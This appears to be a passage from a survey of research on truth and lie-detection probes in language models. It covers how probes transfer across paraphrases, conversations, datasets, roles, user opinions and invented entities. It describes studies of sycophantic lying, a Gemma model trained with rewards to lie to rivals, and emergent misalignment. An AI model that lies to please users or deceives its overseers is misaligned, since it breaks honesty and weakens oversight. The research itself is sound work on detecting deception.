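Typos and stray commas are easy to produce automatically, but people more often say the same thing in other words. Haller and colleagues avoided paraphrases because unusual ones that keep the meaning are hard to generate. Two later experiments tested transferred probes on paraphrases and got very different results.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on correct and incorrect answers, then tested them on new questions, with set phrases such as "To be precise," placed in front of the answers. The AUROC was 0.926, about 7% lower than before. This was a limited test of rewording, because the answers' own words stayed the same.

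*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reworded the questions themselves, by substituting words, restructuring sentences, or translating them into another language and back. In five models fine-tuned on incorrect answers, the AUROC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Substituting words lowered it at least as much as restructuring sentences, so the probe direction seems to have depended on the exact phrasing. Each test used only 106 questions, and the models were trained unusually, so the result may not hold for ordinary models. Neither experiment retrained its probes on the paraphrases, so we can't tell whether the models represented the reworded versions less clearly.

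### False statements earlier in a conversation

Lie detection would usually require reading conversations, where a false statement may come several sentences before the end. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short exchanges in three formats, each with a true or false reply from an assistant. They made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk. They wrote the replies in advance, so the experiment tests whether a probe can detect falsehood in a conversation, not whether a model was lying.

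The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Linear probes trained on plain statements worked fairly well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead of plain statements did not help, and neither did TTPD, the classifier Bürger and colleagues built to handle negation.

Part of the problem may be that the probe reads the last token of the whole conversation, which is unlikely to carry the model's assessment of an earlier claim after some small talk. A probe that read the end of the false statement might still detect that assessment. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens instead ended every conversation with a fixed phrase prompting the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. Probes trained on short conversations with this phrase did much better on long conversations that also had it, but slightly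 worse on some short ones.

A phrase that asked the model to count letters helped less than this one, but it was still better than no phrase. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving every conversation the same ending, and the rest from directing the model back to the question of truth.

Before training and testing, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic. This lets them study the truth direction separately from shifts in the threshold, but someone applying the repair to a single conversation has no such average and would need to estimate it from similar conversations or set a separate threshold for each format. As with the requests that Poulis and colleagues added, the probe may also be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

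### From one set of statements to another

A new dataset changes the subject, the wording and often the kind of reasoning at once. Successful transfer between datasets is good evidence because cues specific to one are unlikely to help on another.

Garg measured this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training classifiers on the statements' words and letter sequences, without any language model. These classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate on comparisons such as whether one number is larger than another, so a probe's success within those datasets shows little about the model. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the classifiers were only 49% accurate, while the published probes for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B reached 97%, so the probes must have used something the models supplied. Yet a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was just 7% accurate on "smaller than"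 statements in the 13B model, and 55% in the 70B model. If two numbers make a "larger than" statement true, the same numbers in the same order make a "smaller than" statement false, so this is a reversal much like the one with negation.

An obvious remedy is to train probes on more varied data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early, large-scale attempt in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, it was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where asking the model directly gave 63%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds.

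| Method, LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression, 41 other datasets | 69.2% |
| Difference of means, 41 other datasets | 70.5% |
| Logistic regression, including the tested datasets | 79.1% |

The figure for asking the model is slightly higher in the second row because the solved examples in the prompt came from different datasets. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. In Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77%.

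Liu and colleagues take this as support for a single truth direction that works across tasks. The probes could also be detecting a difference in style, because for many datasets the false answers were written by GPT-4-turbo and the correct ones came from the datasets. A probe that could tell the two styles apart would transfer well without tracking truth, and this cue would become more useful as more datasets shared it.

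### Probes for a model's own answers

The probes so far in this section mostly assessed text that a researcher had supplied. Others predict whether an answer the model has just generated is correct. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both use true and false labels, but a probe of the second kind can do well by detecting obscure topics. If a question is about an obscure singer, for example, the model will probably get it wrong. Such probes are useful for catching errors, but they are weaker evidence about belief.

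Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes of this kind on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. In Qwen-2.5-7B, probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but usually lost much of their accuracy between other pairs of datasets.

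To explain this, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Most values were below 0.5, but the probes for two general-knowledge datasets, which transferred well to each other, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how well the probes transferred, so similarity of direction accounted for about a third of the variation in transfer.

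"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Low cosines can also exaggerate differences between probes, because when many entries of an activation vary together, two probes can weight different entries and still give similar scores. The probes' failures to transfer are better evidence that they had learned different things.

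Training on more tasks did not solve the problem here. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. A more complex nonlinear probe did no better. These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, but logistic regression trained on their most varied set also scored about ten points lower than a probe that had seen the test datasets. Six datasets may also be too few.

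When Azizian and colleagues trained one linear probe on all seven datasets, it performed nearly as well as the seven separate probes. A single direction can therefore serve all these tasks. The tasks may share a general signal alongside their specific ones, or the probe may add several unrelated signals together. The researchers also tried to make transferred probes safe by raising the threshold for accepting an answer. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of correct ones.

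### Balancing out cues in the answer

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that correctness probes fail on new datasets because they rely on cues such as answer length. They had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer TriviaQA questions, then appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict whether the appended word was right. Since each answer appeared with both words equally often, the probe could not predict the label from the answer or the word alone.

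They trained a small neural network on TriviaQA and tested it, without further training, on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure people and things. The table compares the network's AUROC with that of an ordinary correctness probe, which read the end of the answer.

| Model | Test questions | With appended word | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
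| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The new probe did better in five of the six transfers. In Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe scored higher on TriviaQA itself but lower on the other datasets, which would make sense if it had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. But the scores are modest, and the lowest is not far above chance.

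Balancing also doesn't remove cues completely. If short answers are usually correct, a probe could succeed by predicting agreement when a short answer comes with "True" or a long one with "False". A linear probe can't build that rule by adding up separate signals for length and the appended word, but a neural network can, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. Their best linear probes are therefore informative despite scoring lower in most tests. These probes still reached 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA, which suggests that the models had already combined the appended word with some assessment of the answer.

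The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference between them. When Bhandari and colleagues moved the new probe from the appended word to the end of the answer, still on TriviaQA, it kept an AUROC of 0.70 in Gemma but showed no significant success in Llama or Qwen.

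## Context, user opinions, roles and invented content

Adding relevant evidence around an unchanged statement should change a model's belief in it, but adding random characters should not. The right response is less obvious when a user states an opinion or asks the model to play a role, because the model may say something it doesn't believe, or its belief may actually change. The model has nothing to believe about invented places, but most probes still have to classify sentences about them as true or false.

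### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues tested probes on hypotheses that come after one or more premises. Some items, like the earlier pair about whether four children playing in water are wet, describe a picture that the model can't see. Others come from school science. In one, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. These premises support "December" as the answer to when New York has its shortest days, and contradict "June".

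Each prompt called the premise "correct" or "incorrect" and then did the same for the hypothesis. The *premise effect* is the change that the premise makes to the probe's score for the hypothesis:

premise effect = score after the premise − score with no premise.

The researchers measured sensitivity to irrelevant text by replacing the premise with random characters or an unrelated statement, then dividing the size of the resulting change in score by the premise effect. This ratio, the error, is 0 if the irrelevant text makes no difference, which is the correct result, and 1 if it moves the score as far as the real premise does. For example, if the real premise raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 and random characters raise it to 0.65, the error is 0.5.

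The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the science questions, with each probe at its most accurate layer. The last row is an elicited answer, calculated from the probabilities the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect". With no premise, the average score was about 0.5 in every row.

| Measurement | Accuracy | Score, supported | Score, contradicted | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated statement |
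|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 93% | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 96% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 89% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Difference of means, trained with premises | 89% | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| The model's answer words | 80% | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

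Relevant premises moved every measurement in the right direction, even when the probe was trained without premises. But random characters also moved the scores, and in two of the five rows they moved them about as far as relevant premises did. Training on prompts with premises reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was not consistently better than the smaller one.

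The error ignores direction, so random characters that raised some scores and lowered others would produce a large error even if the changes cancelled out on average. An error of 1 therefore doesn't mean that random characters shift a model's scores as evidence would. Dividing by the premise effect also inflates the error for items on which the real premise hardly mattered, although the researchers left out extreme values when averaging.

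The picture items have a further problem because Schouten and colleagues took their unrelated premises from other items, so the prompt would describe the picture as showing something else. That description is some evidence that the picture doesn't show wet children, so the score should change. Random characters make a cleaner test because they don't describe the picture at all.

The picture items also show how weakly a probe can respond to a denial. Logistic regression trained with premises gave the hypothesis an average score of 0.90 when the prompt called a supporting description correct, and 0.81 when it called the same description incorrect. On the science questions, the same change lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.60. A model could reasonably disregard a denial that conflicts with its existing beliefs, but it has no prior knowledge of an unseen picture. Denying a detailed description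 leaves parts of it open (perhaps there were three children), but that hardly justifies a score of 0.81. The probe seems to respond to the match between premise and hypothesis and to give "incorrect" too little weight.

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by moving the activations at the end of each premise along the probe's direction, towards "false", in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. The probe's scores for supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its scores for contradicted ones rose. A premise's position along the direction therefore has some effect on how the model represents what follows from it. But they measured this effect along the same direction, not in the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the direction influences what the model says.

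### Answers that suit the user

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five types of truth.

| Type | A true example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
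| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four types. The researchers then tested two kinds of dishonesty.

For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and maths questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise (such as a PhD in mathematics) and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a lie. They paired each lie with a case that used the same question and biography but in which the model kept its original answer.

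The *expectation-inverted* set reused Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences, but placed them after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expected falsehoods, so the researchers counted true sentences as lies.

Probes trained on any of the five types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both sets. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

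The labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked compliance with the request would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they didn't consistently track either. The probe trained on everything can't be measuring literal truth, because it learned to rank true sentences above false ones in ordinary text and below them after the dishonest request. It is closer to a measure of whether a sentence is what the user has reason to expect.

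The sycophancy labels are correct only if the model still believes its first answer. But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about a maths question, so a model that defers to it may have changed its mind. A good measure of belief would then rate the new answer as believed, and the researchers would count that as a missed lie.

*Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, then kept the probe fixed while the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model settled on. This would happen if the model's belief had changed, but also if the probe tracked the answer the model was about to give. Unsupervised probes have a related weakness, since they sometimes picked up what a character named Alice thought of a film instead of the sentiment of the film review.

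Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game to separate truth from the expected answer. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. When the model talks to an ally, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could be tracking either. A probe that tracks truth and one that tracks the expected answer would give opposite rankings when it talks to a rival.

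Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. The final-layer activations still encoded the truth, since probes trained on both allies and rivals reached an AUROC of 1.000 on rivals. Probes trained only on allies averaged 0.006 on the same activations because of their narrow training data, not because the model had learned to hide the truth. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones in a similar way.

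The probes trained on both allies and rivals saw about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement. They could also have been reading a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both groups did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. That test used a Gemma-2-9B model that was instructed rather than trained to deceive rivals, and it lied less reliably.

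Jayabahu labelled each prompt from a rival by the value of the secret bit, regardless of the model's answer, while Ying and colleagues labelled sentences that followed the dishonest request by what the user expected. Both made their probes work across contexts by training them on varied ones, but the probes measure different things. Varying the training data doesn't settle which property a probe should track, because that depends on the labels.

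### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues explain their results with the *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*, the idea that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these.

A simplified calculation shows how this could produce poor transfer. Suppose that, in domain A, true statements lie at g + a from the average and false ones at the opposite point, where g is a general direction and a is specific to the domain. In domain B, the specific direction is b. A difference-of-means probe trained on A points along g + a. If g is perpendicular to both a and b, the probe gives true statements in B a score of

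(g + a) · (g + b) = |g|² + a · b.

When a and b are unrelated, only |g|² remains, and random variation can exceed it if g is short. When a and b point in sufficiently opposite directions, the probe's classifications reverse. The failure on negation is the special case where a is the polarity-sensitive direction and b = −a. Training on many domains tends to average out the domain-specific parts, leaving a direction close to g.

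Ying and colleagues looked for such directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what was left. The first five directions they found this way were accurate across all domains. The first had accuracies from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a benchmark about concealing insider trading. After removing these five and the directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they could still train probes that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the others.

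This is good evidence for specific directions. The evidence for general ones is weaker, because the training data for the all-domain probe included examples of every kind of dishonesty on which it succeeded. The probe could have combined several specific signals, a possibility the researchers raise. Testing it on a kind of dishonesty left out of its training would be more informative.

The researchers could predict how well a probe would transfer to another dataset almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the other dataset. They used a version of the cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more:

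similarity = wᴬ · Σwᴮ / √[(wᴬ · Σwᴬ)(wᴮ · Σwᴮ)],

where wᴬ and wᴮ are the two probes' weights and Σ describes how the test activations vary together. The ordinary cosine reached an R² of only 0.56, which confirms that it can badly understate how much two probes have in common. The weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was nearly perfect on that data, so any probe that correlated strongly with it had to do well too. The close fit is therefore less surprising than it looks, and it leaves open why the directions differ in the first place.

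Part of the difference seems to arise when developers turn a *base model*, trained only to predict text, into a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the evidence is only a correlation. Even the base-model probes would be poor lie detectors.

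They also tested whether the directions affect answers by adding them to Llama-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised the difference (correct minus wrong) by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a change of −0.07 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 0.93.

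One explanation is that the general direction includes variation related to sycophancy, which doesn't help with factual questions, and the sycophancy-specific direction did make answers even worse. Another explanation is that the model uses only the specific directions, and the general one is a by-product of combining them. In either case, a direction can be good for detecting truth but poor for changing what a model says. Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, where at one layer the more accurate truth probe had the weaker influence on answers.

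### Playing someone with other beliefs

A model playing Darwin will assert things that it denies when speaking as itself. Sturgeon and colleagues measured whether its internal assessment also changes, using 15 roles (ten historical figures and five typical people of a given era). For each role, they compared 120 false claims that the character would have accepted with 120 false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

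The researchers gave models the roles by describing the character in a prompt or by starting the conversation with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer answers in character to its own usual answers, and then to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other situations.

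They trained the probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also had the model assert each false claim and then challenged it, a test that other researchers had used on implanted beliefs. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training | False claims probed | Change in probe score | Claims defended when challenged |
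|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Those the character accepted | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | Those the character accepted | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | Those denying atrocities or endorsing their perpetrators | +0.28 | 56% |

The 56% in the last row covers a wider range of false claims than the probe score beside it, so the comparison is inexact.

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model identify itself as the character in 98% of answers, but the probe scores barely changed. When challenged, the model gave up most of the character's false beliefs but defended 65% of the claims that were true both in the character's time and now. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. These results suggest that the model played the character without adopting its beliefs. Open Character Training had a larger effect, but it changed the probe scores much less than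 the model's behaviour.

The role still affected the probe scores. For all 15 roles, under prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, false claims that the character accepted rose in score relative to false claims that the character rejected. The researchers argue that the probes were not simply detecting what the character would say, because the direction that best separated accepted from rejected claims was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. That argument relies on the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues' results give reason to distrust.

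Sturgeon and colleagues have other doubts about their probe. It may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it, and they trained it on plain facts but applied it to plausible falsehoods. Their results fit these doubts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the claims that characters accepted scored 0.43. Fine-tuning had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model took on any role, well above the 0 of an ordinary false statement. The model may have been less sure that these claims were false, or the probe may have been responding to their plausibility.

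Text format also affects how well a probe works. The researchers trained the original probe on plain text and then applied it to statements inside a chat message. At layer 56 of Llama it still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than guessing, so they relied mainly on layer 56. However, the figure of 0.12 for Open Character Training comes from a probe retrained on the altered model at layer 30. They report 0.20 at layer 56.

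### Sentences with nothing to believe

Training a linear probe puts true statements towards one end of its truth direction and false ones towards the other, but it doesn't put statements about invented things in the middle. If unfamiliar names push activations towards the false end, the probe will classify "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as false with high confidence. Passing the negation test would make this worse, because the probe would then also have to classify "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" as true with high confidence.

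Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how often this happens in 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They generated the invented names with a program that imitates the letter patterns of real ones. The statements with invented names included the claims that Alostat treats candigemia and that a kharter is not a greging.

They let two-way probes abstain with *conformal prediction*, which uses a separate set of labelled statements to work out which scores are typical of true statements and which of false ones. They counted a statement as "neither" unless its score fitted exactly one of the two groups. The probes still often classified invented statements as true or false with confidence. Asking the models directly did not solve the problem, because the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose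 "false" too often.

Their own probe, *sAwMIL*, combines three linear probes. One separates true statements from everything else, one does the same for false statements, and one for statements that are neither. Each is trained in three steps:

1. The classifier receives whole sentences, with a label for each sentence but not for individual tokens, and learns which tokens best distinguish its target group.
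2. The researchers label the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only in the part of the sentence that settles its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", this is "Latvia".
3. They train an ordinary linear classifier on the labelled tokens.

A final step converts the three scores, z₁, z₂ and z₃, into probabilities that sum to 1, after adjusting the scale of each:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)].

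Unlike a two-way probe, this one can give low probabilities to both "true" and "false". It classified statements much better than the two-way probes and transferred better to new topics. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well on familiar topics, so much of the gain there came from adding the third category. Searching all the tokens mainly helped with transfer and with reading whole sentences.

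Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood along a single axis. The training method could produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −1). True and false statements are then opposite along the first axis. But the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, 0.5), and for false statements it is (−1.5, 0.5). The cosine between these directions is −0.8 rather than −1, because each probe also has to exclude the invented statements.

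The third probe may be detecting strange names rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a substitute for facts a model hasn't learned, and suggest testing with events from after its training. Real but very obscure towns would also be a useful test. A probe for missing knowledge should put these towns in the third category when the model can't give their locations, even if their names look ordinary.

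### Retraining a probe with altered labels

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used these invented statements in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* to test how stable a model's beliefs are. They added statements from fiction that a model has probably encountered, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Their method, *P-StaT*, first trains a probe to separate true statements from all others. It then relabels one group, such as the invented statements, as true and retrains the probe. The *retraction rate* is the share of true statements accepted by the first probe that the retrained probe rejects. If the first probe classifies 500 true statements as true and the retrained probe rejects ten of them, the rate is 2%.

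An earlier version of the paper reported rates of up to 32.7% for probes. In the current version, which covers 21 models and uses the sAwMIL method, the median rates are below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. As a control, Dies and colleagues also relabelled random vectors that resembled activations statistically but came from no sentence at all. Adding up the counts from all 21 models gives these rates:

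| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, letter patterns of real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, letter patterns of fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Random vectors disturbed the probe about as much as invented statements did, except for cities, where they disturbed it more than twice as much. A model can't have beliefs about vectors that represent no text, so the retractions in the last row must come from the classifier. With a difference-of-means probe, random vectors caused retraction rates from about 30% to nearly 100%. Dies and colleagues attribute these rates to the probe, because it depends on group averages, which the random vectors shift.

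The same objection applies to the first three rows. The model is never told that Staakess is real. Relabelling changes only the classifier, and the model's activations for "The city of Surat is located in India" are identical before and after, so the model hasn't withdrawn a belief. The retraction rate does measure how well separated the groups of activations are, since new labels will rarely change the verdict on true statements that lie far from the others. But it doesn't measure what the model would do if it were persuaded that Staakess existed.

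Haller and colleagues, by contrast, changed the text but kept the labels correct when they retrained their probes, so a drop in performance could reflect a change in the model's activations.

To test the model's stability, a researcher could keep a probe fixed and change what the model reads. Jayabahu showed that retraining the probe instead can give very different results, using 14 wordings of the instructions for the secret-bit game with Llama-3.1-8B. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation. A single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

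A fixed probe can also mislead. Jayabahu trained probes on prompts that stated the bit and applied them to prompts where the model had to work it out. The AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although retrained probes reached 1.000. Using both fixed and retrained probes helps identify which results depend on the choice of probe. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for Open Character Training. Both probes showed a rise in the false claims that characters accepted, relative to those they rejected. Only the retrained probe showed a fall in modern truths that the characters would have denied. That part of the change in worldview is therefore less certain, although the model also denied such truths more often.

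P-StaT's test of answers does change what the model reads. Dies and colleagues showed the model 100 statements from one group before asking whether a true statement was true, false or neither. After invented statements, the median retraction rate was 51% to 53% for cities and 49% to 67% for word meanings. After fictional statements, it was 17% to 27% for cities and 29% to 34% for word meanings. The earlier version reported at most 36.3% for answers.

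Some of these retractions are milder than the word suggests, because a model that switched from "true" to "neither" counted as having retracted the statement. Even that switch is unwarranted, since a list of imaginary towns is no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. The ordering of the groups stayed much the same with 20 or 50 statements, and when the baseline prompt also began with a list of true statements, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the ordering. Unfamiliar claims may disrupt the models' answers more, as the researchers propose. Applying a fixed probe after the same 100 statements could help show whether the models' internal assessments changed along with their answers.

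## Beliefs read from a model's answers

A probe needs a model's activations, and the developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't release them. To study those models, researchers have to infer beliefs from the models' answers and choices. Language models from 2019 to 2021 did badly when researchers added "not" to a question or reworded it. Current models handle some of these changes almost perfectly and others poorly, depending largely on the kind of answer required.

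### Four kinds of question

Researchers elicit beliefs in four main ways, shown here for a patient who may have kidney disease.

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the patient have the disease? | A verdict |
| P(True) | Is it true or false that the patient has the disease? | The relative probability of the words "true" and "false" |
| Stated probability | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? | A number the model writes |
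| Choice or bet | Should the patient be screened? | A decision from which the researcher infers a belief |

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident the model is, and some models overuse one of the two words. P(True) does show this, but it requires access to the model's word probabilities and becomes less accurate on misspelt or translated text. A stated probability requires only the text of the reply.

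Bets work as they do in economics. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event probability p expects to gain

p · r − (1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than 1 / (r + 1). A model that accepts the bet at r = 4 but refuses it at r = 2 therefore acts as if p were between 0.20 and 0.33. This inference assumes that the model is trying to maximise its expected points.

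### Reasons to distrust answers

A model can describe its beliefs without consulting any internal record of them. Levinstein and Herrmann see this as a reason not to take its reports on trust, but the reports could still be accurate. If a model's stated probabilities predict its choices in other situations, they are useful measurements regardless of how the model produces them.

Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that models show a narrow range of behaviour. A person who keeps investing in the stock market probably expects it to rise, even if they never say so, whereas a language model only produces text. That text can include medical decisions, votes in a game or computer code, so it provides broader evidence than answers to direct questions alone. But the stakes in these experiments are usually imaginary, such as points in a bet.

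Their remaining objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a model can use anything in a prompt, or missing from it, as evidence in its reply, so no wording simply reveals what the model thinks. The same problem affects experiments on people. Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same options are described differently, but some economists reply that the participants may have learned something from the description. An offer of 19:1 odds, for example, might suggest that the event is unlikely. A model that lowers its estimate after seeing the odds could be reasoning sensibly, but the researcher would no longer be measuring the belief it had before.

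### Negated questions

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran an early large-scale test of negation on five models that fill in blanks. They compared each model's first choice of word for sentences such as "Birds can ___" with its first choice for the negated versions. BERT-large completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave that word a slightly higher probability than it had after "Birds can ___". In the largest group of about 20,000 facts, BERT-large's first choice stayed the same for 45% of sentences, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an earlier model.

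Irrelevant words also misled the models. BERT-large completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". Kassner and Schütze took sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly and put a plausible wrong answer in front of each one. The model's accuracy on these sentences fell from 100% to 40%.

Filling a blank differs from judging a statement because the model has to supply some word, and "fly" is common in sentences about birds. Kassner and Schütze showed how much the task matters by training a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It completed only about 20% of unseen sentences correctly. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences true or false, it labelled all the unseen ones correctly. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to handle negation instead of revealing an existing ability, but the result shows that BERT's design does not prevent it from learning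 to do so.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, published in October 2026, tested eight newer models on the same problem. The researchers built 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", from six benchmarks on facts, logic and images. They counted how often a model that had answered the original correctly gave the same answer to the negated version.

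| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If a model used its knowledge that Madrid is the capital to exclude Madrid, greater confidence should have made repetition less common. When models changed their answers, they nearly always gave something of the right type, such as another city.

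These high rates don't show that the models believe Madrid is not the capital of Spain. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model may have treated "not" as a mistake. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna check each question for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation to exclude unclear ones, but it still repeated its original answer to about half of the questions that passed. It may interpret "not" correctly when a task draws attention to the word but overlook it when simply answering.

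Models do much better when they state probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for the probability of a claim and of its negation in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. Potash also checked whether the probabilities of all the possible explanations of some evidence added up to 1. Across these checks, the median error was at most 0.02 for every model. On a related task, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that the numbers language models assigned to pairs of words such as "likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100% than people's numbers did.

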